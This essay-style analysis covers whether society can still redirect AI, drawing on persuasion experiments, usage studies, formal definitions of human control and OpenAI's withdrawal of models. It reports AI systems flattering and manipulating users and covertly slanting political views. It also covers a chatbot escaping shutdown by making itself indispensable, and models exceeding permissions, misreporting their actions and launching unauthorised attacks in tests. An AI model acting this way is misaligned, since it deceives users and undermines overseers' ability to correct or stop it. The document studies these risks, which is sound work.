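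Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) said that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring AI safety did well. It said strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

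On one reading of these events, the obstacle is now turning preferences into a decision. Most Americans already want AI to develop more slowly, but an election gives each voter one choice covering many issues, and a president can veto what Congress passes. On this reading, campaigners should concentrate on finding a measure that can pass and getting it to a vote, since more persuasion about the dangers would add little.

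The other reading is that people's preferences are still the obstacle. Many voters may want slower AI only mildly, or only until they learn what they would have to give up under a particular restriction. That would explain why AI decided so few votes. Campaigners would then still have to persuade people that restrictions are worth the sacrifice.

The evidence fits both readings. The midterms are weak evidence that voters don't care, because someone can strongly favour restricting AI and still vote on prices or healthcare. The AP-NORC poll is equally weak evidence that a majority would support any particular law. But it counts against the idea that AI has already made Americans content with its present course, since so many say they are not.

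But Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity, and a worldwide decision would need at least China's agreement. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

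The US and Chinese governments may both want restraint but lack a way to commit to it, or each may mainly want the other to hold back. Either way, they have not yet told anyone what to stop doing, or when. By Stemplowska's standard, a joint pause is not feasible until the people who would have to carry it out can know what their parts are. The two governments could work this out through the regular dialogue on AI that they announced along with a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

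## What experiments and usage data show about AI shaping human choices

Experiments can test whether AI changes people's opinions. Researchers randomly pick some people to talk to an AI system that tries to influence them, give the others a conversation about something unrelated, and compare the two groups' opinions afterwards. Because the groups are random, a large difference between them is very probably due to the conversation. A poll can show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but not whether AI helped form their opinions.

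Nearly all of this research concerns the choosing step, since it measures what people come to want, but very little of it measures what they want done about AI.

### One conversation about politics

The largest experiments took place in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults and used 19 language models to argue about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people about 9 points further towards the model's position than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, or 26 if they initially disagreed.

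Tailoring AI's arguments to people's personalities added less than a point to their persuasive effect, although many people worry that AI will manipulate them this way. Asking for facts and evidence made a bigger difference. Models told to supply them moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combination, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, against 16 percent on average. People seem to respond to the number of claims, and models that make more claims tend to get more of them wrong. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, since a model told to make up information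 made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Someone who changed her mind about an AI law after the most persuasive kind of conversation would have been responding to reasons, but nearly a third of them might be false.

Voters' preferences between well-known candidates moved less. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). The chatbots moved preferences by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale. That is still a lot for politics, since Vargiu and Nai (2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*) put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

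In Canada, people whose chatbot supported Mark Carney were about 8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people whose chatbot supported his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after conversations with his chatbot, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, including Canada and Poland, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, despite instructions to be truthful. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

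*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but in the much larger UK experiments, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that chatbots influence moderates most and may entrench people with extreme views.

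In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose their issues and spent about eight hours preparing, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. The advantage came from the volume of text AI produced. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, since the share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no connection with whether they thought the partner had made things up.

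The choosing step requires people to act on their opinions as well as form them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The instructions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. AI might therefore help campaigners for restrictions, because a majority already thinks AI is moving too fast and the campaigners need some of those people to act. Signing a petition is easy, though, and AI may be less effective at getting people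 to do something harder.

### How long the effects last

Most of AI's measured effect on people's opinions faded within months. In the UK experiments of 2024 and 2025, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues later asked 2,782 people for their opinions again, five to ten months after they had talked to an AI or a human persuader. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

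Lin and colleagues reported that about a third of their effect on Americans' preferences remained more than a month later. They calculated this by fitting the equation

t₂ − t₀ = b₀ + b₁(t₁ − t₀) + b₂t₀,

where t₀, t₁ and t₂ are a person's preference before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up. The coefficient b₁ is the share of the immediate change that was still there later, and it came to 0.34. But this calculation follows people whose preferences moved, instead of comparing the groups that the researchers had randomly assigned. The direct comparison put the remaining effect at 26 percent of the original, and could not rule out that it was zero. Lin and colleagues showed with simulations that a direct comparison would often miss a real effect of this size. That is a fair defence of their method, but it leaves the evidence for a lasting change weaker than "a third" suggests.

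The persuasive effect of one conversation seems to mostly fade, which is reassuring about slow changes in a society's values. Fading is less reassuring about a campaign against a particular law, because a political fink that starts operating after an AI accident only has to keep support for the law low until parliament votes.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with an AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to what people fear an AI company might do. The researchers built an assistant with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

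For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used a normal assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

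The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one survey question as a hypothetical ballot, they found that the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent of the votes and the secret campaign about 1 percent. The margin of error for the secret campaign ran from 1.6 points opposite the intended direction to 3.7 points in it.

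The secret campaign failed largely because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the users. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but by the end 40 percent of users had still never heard the assistant mention it. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it would average less than 0.06 standard deviations among them. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up.

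An assistant that raised the subject more often might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch. In May 2025, users soon noticed when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that regulators and customers could then see it. Their study is the best evidence so far against the fear that assistants are quietly changing people's politics, but it covers only eight weeks and one policy, and users may give an assistant more openings to talk about AI than about basic income.

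### Influence nobody intends

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The researchers chose the slant, but an assistant could pick one up from its training without its company intending it. An official who drafts a briefing on AI policy with such an assistant might come to favour the same side.

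Flattery is another unplanned influence. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, flattering replies made participants more certain that they were right in a personal quarrel and less willing to make up. Participants also rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. Companies that train their models to please users therefore have a reason to leave the flattery in. A minister who wants to put off regulating AI for another year, and asks such a model whether that is reasonable, will probably be told that it is.

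Even a prediction can change what people choose. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, showed this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that philosophers use to study rational choice. It works as follows:

1. There are two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing.
2. Participants learn that an AI system has already predicted whether they will take both boxes or only Box B.
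3. If it predicted "only Box B", Box B contains $3. If it predicted "both", Box B is empty.
4. Participants do not know the prediction, but they know that nothing they do now can change what is in the box.
5. They take both boxes or only Box B, and keep the money.

| | Prediction: only Box B | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

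Taking both boxes earns a dollar more whether Box B is full or empty. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may reason that if they take only Box B, the AI will have predicted it and the box will be full.

In the first study, 41 percent of participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42 to 45 percent for AI and 15 percent for a random process. Across the two studies combined, believing that an AI had made the prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The AI had not predicted anything, and the researchers had told participants nothing about its accuracy.

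Trust in the AI's accuracy does not fully explain these choices. Let p be the chance that the prediction is right, whichever choice a person makes. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted expects 3p dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from taking both, so taking only Box B is better when p is above two-thirds. In the second study, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 percent on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the choice also depends on how closely people's actions match what they expect themselves to do.

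By analogy, people who hear that AI forecasts no serious regulation may stop working for it, although the experiment tested predictions of a person's own behaviour. The effect may not be specific to AI. In imaginary scenarios such as a job interview, 27 percent of choices gave up the sure benefit after an AI's prediction and 37 percent after a human expert's, against 11 percent with no prediction. Confident forecasts from human pundits may therefore discourage people as much as confident AI forecasts. The prediction influenced participants' choices but didn't take away their ability to choose, since nothing stopped them from taking both boxes and most of them did.

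### Real conversations

Records of ordinary use can show how often effects like those found in experiments occur outside them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

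Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had a language model rate each conversation from "none" to "severe". In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user might leave all their moral judgments to the assistant. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily.

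The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written for them. They found distorted beliefs of this kind in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice often don't go back to tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those about software.

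The assistant distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with what users already thought, and less often by making things up. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits Cheng and colleagues' laboratory findings. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who sent in ratings.

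Sharma and colleagues stress that their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. In one example, a person who values a forest asks an AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates their view. This person counts as disempowered under the definition but can still write their own comment. The low rates therefore suggest that Claude rarely misleads people badly, but they don't measure whether its users are losing the ability to decide for themselves. Ratings of single conversations would also miss an assistant that shifted someone's opinions slightly every day for years.

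Slow changes may be easier to see across many users. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from what people write and repeat them to users. The users become more confident in those beliefs and write them down, and the next models learn from that writing. The loop appeared in simulations, where false beliefs could become fixed. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT, the researchers found that the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and did not recover. That fits the hypothesis, but the drop could also have occurred because new versions attracted different users or led people to use them for different tasks.

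### When AI corrects people

The same flow of facts can also improve people's judgment. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was just as strong two months later. Velez and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind. AI can presumably also correct the false belief that no government has any power over AI companies.

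Warnings may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which some participants read a short general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their minds. Reading a warning takes almost no effort, so protecting people from this kind of influence need not require keeping them away from AI.

### Opinions about AI itself

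Few studies have tested whether AI changes people's views about AI or its regulation. The closest is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), in which 746 people helped divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for instance, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each participant tried three methods: joining a discussion with four AI agents, letting an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. People changed their views significantly with all three methods, and changed them more when they joined the discussion than when an agent spoke for them.

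This shows discussion with AI can move opinions on AI policy, but the agents were not trying to make people more or less favourable to AI. The size of the budget was also fixed, so nobody could propose spending more on safety or halting development. In separate simulations, agents had more influence on the result when they wrote at greater length or cooperated less. If governments consult the public in this way, people who know how to instruct their agents could get more of what they want.

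Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment that more closely resembles a company defending its own industry. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version improved opinions of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Their main experiment is also relevant because OpenAI's chief executive chairs a non-profit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

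Other studies have looked for biases in the models themselves. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined models' estimates of the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3 percent higher when the question mentioned Anthropic than when it mentioned other companies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was lower when the question mentioned Google. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling a model which system it was, truly or falsely, affected its preferences among AI companies and their chief executives. Neither study shows that users adopt these biases, and the differences in the forecasts are small and inconsistent.

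Public opinion gives some evidence that AI has not been winning people over. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. Over the same period, AI went from a specialist tool to one that at least 700 million people use every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But almost all the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, and the figure then stayed roughly level while use kept growing. Nobody knows whether it would have kept rising if people had not been using AI.

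### From individuals to a society

The persuasion experiments leave little doubt that AI can change the opinion of someone who is paying attention, but they are also evidence that the person can still choose. Larry would not take a red sugar ball however many facts he heard about it, whereas people whose opinions move 9 points after nine minutes of evidence are responding to reasons. Somebody with better evidence could presumably move them back. But false claims seem to work about as well as true ones, which is less reassuring.

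Most of these experiments let people hear only one side. In a real campaign over AI regulation, both sides could use AI, and their efforts might largely cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a campaign over AI regulation, those companies would have a stake in the outcome.

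The eight-week field experiment is more realistic, but only one of its three groups had a slanted assistant, and those people's friends, newspapers and colleagues were unaffected. If every assistant in a country had the same slant, people would also hear the slanted view from one another, which could make the effect larger. Journalists would also be more likely to notice, which could make it smaller. Settling this would require comparing whole towns or countries rather than randomly assigned individuals. The assistant in the experiment was also slanted against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A company that slanted its assistant would push everyone the same way, and changing even one vote in a hundred could then overturn a narrow majority.

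Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting of experiments but have no control group, so they cannot show what the same people would have believed without AI.

These studies measure how far AI moves people's opinions. None directly tests the choosing conditional, which concerns what people would do if they had good reason to redirect AI. Suppose AI lowers support for regulation from 60 to 50 percent in one country, but support would still jump to 90 percent after a serious accident. In another country, support stays at 60 percent, but people have become so used to AI that no accident would raise it. An experiment that measured opinions before any accident would find a large effect in the first country and none in the second, although only the second has lost its ability to respond.

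## How an unused ability to redirect AI could be tested

A glassmaker can find out how fragile a batch of vases is by smashing a few of them. Nobody can test humanity's ability to redirect AI this way, because there is only one humanity and it has never tried to redirect AI on a large scale, so there are no large-scale successes or failures to count.

Finks also make testing difficult because a realistic test may set off the fink, while an unrealistic one may not reveal it. The government whose cloud company can withdraw its services on receiving a shutdown order faces this problem. If the government rehearses with an order that looks genuine, it may lose the services it would need in an emergency. If it marks the order "exercise only", the company will probably cooperate, and the government will learn little about what would happen after a real order.

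A test is less risky when people can reverse its effects. An electrician can trip a circuit-breaker to check it and then switch the power back on. If a board's charter dissolves it when it votes for a halt, even one trial vote would end the board, but a lawyer can find the clause by reading the charter. Laws, contracts and staff lists give evidence about an ability without anyone using it. Such documents give much less evidence about an AI system that would start a persuasion campaign if support for restrictions grew, because even its developers may not know that it would do this.

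### Obeying an order that nobody gives

Formal definitions can't show whether humans have the ability, but they help to specify what a test should measure. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model one AI system and one person who can ask it to shut down. Their example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping the user talking. Events happen in this order:

1. The chatbot acts, and may influence the user.
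2. The user asks it to shut down (H = 0) or does not.
3. The chatbot decides how to respond.
4. It shuts down (S = 0) or continues.
5. The user ends up better or worse off, as measured by U, where zero is neutral.

Carey and Everitt require three things of the system:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The system is certain to shut down if the person asks.
- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect to be worse off if the system continues than if it stops.
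- Caution: shutting the system down would not leave the person worse off than neutral, on average.

The notation do(H = 0) means that we stipulate a request to "shut down", whatever the user would really have done, and work out what follows. Obedience is therefore a version of the execution conditional. A chatbot that has charmed its user into never wanting to stop still counts as obedient if it would stop when she asked.

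Vigilance is closer to the choosing conditional, because it requires the person to ask when there is good reason to. The system's real behaviour, including what it will do, determines what she should expect. If the system hides a harmful plan and she therefore fails to ask, she is not vigilant, even though nothing she saw alarmed her.

The caution requirement stops a system from escaping shutdown by making itself indispensable. If a country's hospitals could no longer run without AI, its government might have good reason to leave the AI on, so a vigilant and well-informed government would never ask for a shutdown. The AI would still be obedient and the government still vigilant, but the country could not shut the AI down without closing its hospitals.

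The model also shows why good outcomes are not enough to show that the user has control. In one version of the example, the chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It has worked out what she really wants, so it still shuts down when it should. This is a mimic of control, since the right thing happens but not because she asked for it. To expose the mimic, Carey and Everitt consider what would happen if she came to want simply to be obeyed. This chatbot would then do the wrong thing every time.

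They prove that a system is obedient and keeps the person vigilant if and only if leaving it on would be at least as good for her as shutting it down, however she changed her mind, as long as she stayed vigilant. The requirement that she stay vigilant excludes the changes people fear most from AI, those that make someone stop noticing danger.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the definition also fails to rule out shaping people's preferences. A system could meet all three requirements and still influence people's moods or preferences, if it did enough good to make leaving it on worthwhile. They imagine one that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Anyone applying the definition would also have to decide whether U should reflect the person's preferences before or after the influence. If U reflects the later preferences, successful manipulation could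 pass the test, as it could with Kanwal and Tran's measure of endorsement.

Obedience is also the easiest of the three to test, because an inspector can send a shutdown request and watch what happens. Vigilance and caution are harder to test because they depend on what is really good for people, and a developer who already knew that would have much less need for people's instructions. Regulators may therefore test the execution step thoroughly and neglect the choosing step.

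### Counting the goals people could attain

Another approach is to measure how much power people have. In Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a person's power depends on how well she could attain each of many possible goals. The two researchers want AI systems to increase this quantity, but it could also help to track whether people are losing power. In simplified form,

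power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is the chance that she would attain goal g if she pursued it, and the sum covers all the possible goals. Setting ζ above 1 gives extra weight to goals that she could attain reliably. Someone who can pick any one of eight goals and be certain of attaining it has three bits of power.

Suppose a public has four possible goals for AI policy: a ban, a pause, licensing and no change. Suppose also that it would have a 90 percent chance of achieving whichever one it pursued. With ζ = 2, its power is log₂(4 × 0.81), or about 1.70 bits. If a ban becomes impossible, its power falls to about 1.28 bits even if nobody wanted a ban, which fits Berlin's view of locked doors. But if AI persuades everyone to want no change, and the other goals remain just as achievable, the public's power stays at about 1.70 bits.

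Heitzig and Potham designed the measure to work this way. They avoid estimating people's actual goals because goals change and observers cannot reliably infer them from behaviour. The revised measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) includes an axiom that power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. The measure therefore fits the view that a changed preference is a change of mind, not a loss of ability.

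C(g) can reflect some damage to people's judgment because it depends on a model of how people behave when they have a goal, including the mistakes they make. If years of relying on AI made legislators worse at writing laws, their chance of achieving a pause would fall. But C(g) is calculated as if they had already adopted that goal, so it does not measure whether they could come to adopt it. Larry's phobia raises the same difficulty for the conditional analysis.

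Heitzig and Potham also note that an AI system could sometimes increase people's power by deceiving them about one another. Suppose each of several governments would pause AI only if it expected the others to. A system that falsely told each government that the others had promised to pause might make a pause more attainable, and the measure would count this as a gain. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising a system for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts.

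They also propose a variant that gives more weight to the goals people probably have, and updates those weights as the system learns. This can worsen the problem of shaped preferences. Suppose the only two possible goals are a ban, which people have a 10 percent chance of attaining, and no change, which they have a 95 percent chance of attaining. With equal weights, the average of the squared chances is about 0.46. If AI persuades people to want no change, and the weight on that goal rises to 90 percent, the average rises to about 0.81. People would appear to have gained power even though their chance of attaining each goal had not changed.

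*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares this measure with empowerment, an older measure of how much a person's actions could influence what happens next. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three turns. One machine gives her seven switches but blocks all her goals, and another freezes the switches but lets her attain any goal. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the first machine and about 3.7 with the second. Citizens who can adjust every setting on their AI assistants but cannot restrict the companies that make them are in a similar position to the person using the first machine.

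They also propose a statistic that a company could calculate from its usage logs. Let p be the share of interactions in which users attain the goal they are pursuing, and q the share in which they would attain it by chance. The statistic is

d = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The score d is the minimum an observer could learn about users' goals from what happens. With four equally common goals, a 90 percent success rate and a 25 percent chance rate, d is about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. It has to be read alongside p, because a system that never gave users what they wanted would still score about 0.42 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system to raise its own score, since that would corrupt the measurement.

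The logs only show the goals that users bring to the system. Suppose a user used to ask her assistant to help organise petitions against an AI company, and now asks it to summarise the company's safety promises. The assistant does what she asks both times, so its success rate would not show if it had talked her out of organising petitions.

### Control as setting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. So if the public wants AI to continue on its present course, and could not have got anything else, getting what it wants does not show that it is in control.

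On this account, a group can lose the ability to set goals in several ways. It may be unable to come together to choose any, which may already be humanity's position. It may lose the ability in only one area, or be unable to replace a goal once it has one. People may also give up after a first failure. A country that abandoned AI regulation for good because one bill had failed would have lost some control, even if no AI system had gained any.

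Achieving goals also requires what Chin and colleagues call a control loop, made up of sensing, deciding and intervening. This division helps in designing tests. For example, if a news service buries reports of accidents, the fault is in sensing, and nobody will find it by checking whether inspectors can enter a data centre.

This account is closer than the others to what people mean when they say that humans could still change course, but it provides a checklist rather than a score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that there is no agreed scale for society's capacity to monitor and interrupt AI. Its definition of permanent disempowerment suggests another item for the checklist. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way of regaining it.

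### When the success rate rises and the ability shrinks

Any single score can mislead if it covers only one of the two steps. With R, D and E standing for the good reason, the decision and its effect, as before,

P(D and E | R) = P(D | R) × P(E | D and R).

In this worked example, which uses invented figures, AI makes people much less likely to decide to redirect it, while better technology makes such a decision slightly easier to enforce.

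| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deciding, given good reason | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success, given that decision | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Chance of deciding and succeeding | 0.54 | 0.0475 |

The chance that humans will redirect AI when they have good reason to has fallen from 54 percent to about 5 percent. But someone who measured only the chance that they would succeed if they decided to redirect it, as Brennan and Southwood's definition of feasibility does, would report an improvement.

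One change can produce both effects. Suppose a government used to act on most warnings about AI, including hard ones that required it to confront large companies. It now acts only on the easiest, such as a warning about a chatbot that hardly anyone uses. Its success rate rises to nearly 100% because it has stopped attempting the hard ones.

Occasions when a government did nothing are therefore evidence too. With the "before" figures, the chance that a government makes no decision three times in a row, despite a good reason each time, is 0.4³, or about 6 percent. With the "after" figures, it is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. Three such occasions would be strong evidence that the chance of deciding had fallen, if they were independent and everyone agreed that the reasons were good. But in practice, people who oppose regulation will say that the reasons were never good enough.

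### Two reversals at OpenAI

Humanity has no record of redirecting AI, but individual companies have withdrawn models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested because they relied on it for work or had grown attached to it. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

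OpenAI could clearly switch GPT-4o off, since it did so twice. The first decision did not last because users wanted the model back, and the model had helped to create that wish. It was known for its warmth and flattery, and in April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made it flatter people even more. The users' protest worked like a mask, because it stopped OpenAI from carrying out its decision without removing its power to do so. A government that tried to remove a popular assistant might face the same reaction from voters, so a test of the execution step should check whether a decision lasts through the first weeks of complaints.

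But OpenAI was replacing an old model with a newer one, not trying to slow AI down, and keeping customers happy is a sensible reason for a company to change its mind. The case shows that people can become attached enough to a model to affect a company's decision, but not that their attachment would defeat a decision made for safety.

The second case did concern safety. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations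 (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). One tested whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

This is evidence that the choosing step can work inside a company. Bad test results gave OpenAI a reason to stop, and it did, even though this had drawbacks. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In one respect, stopping was easier than with GPT-4o, because nobody outside the company had yet grown attached to the new model.

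The delay was still a small change of direction. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model while it worked on the faults, and *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Delaying one release to fix its faults is a normal part of making products safe, and it doesn't show what the company would do if it could not fix them.

The two cases show even less about society, which has no equivalent of OpenAI's executives. Outsiders also tend to hear about releases that companies cancel but not about those that go ahead despite worrying results, so public cases may make companies look more responsive than they are. Rivals may choose differently. Jackson argues that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong incentives to push past safety concerns to catch up.

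OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was a mimic of public control. Many of the Americans who think AI is developing too fast were presumably pleased, but their wishes did not cause the decision, and they could not have stopped the release if OpenAI had wanted to go ahead. Jackson thinks OpenAI decided correctly, but that no private company should make such decisions. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A better test of society's ability to redirect AI would be whether a government that received such a report could and would act on it.

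### Drills

A drill can test parts of the ability before anyone needs the whole ability. Hospitals cut the mains supply to check that their generators start. A government could likewise have a ministry work for a week without its AI systems, and record which tasks the staff completed and how many mistakes they made. This would apply Tugby's test of whether officials could still judge a warning about AI without their AI advisers.

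In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported a measurement of this kind from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods, not randomly assigned groups, so something else may explain part of the decline. Examinations in which doctors used AI would not have revealed it.

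Regulators could also rehearse a recall by asking a company to take a minor model offline and timing how long it takes. A minor model is a safe choice if the company might respond by withdrawing a service, and the regulator could check its contracts first. The rehearsal is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the company can't find everyone who is running the model during a rehearsal, it won't be able to in an emergency, but a company that complies quickly when little is at stake may still resist when billions of dollars are.

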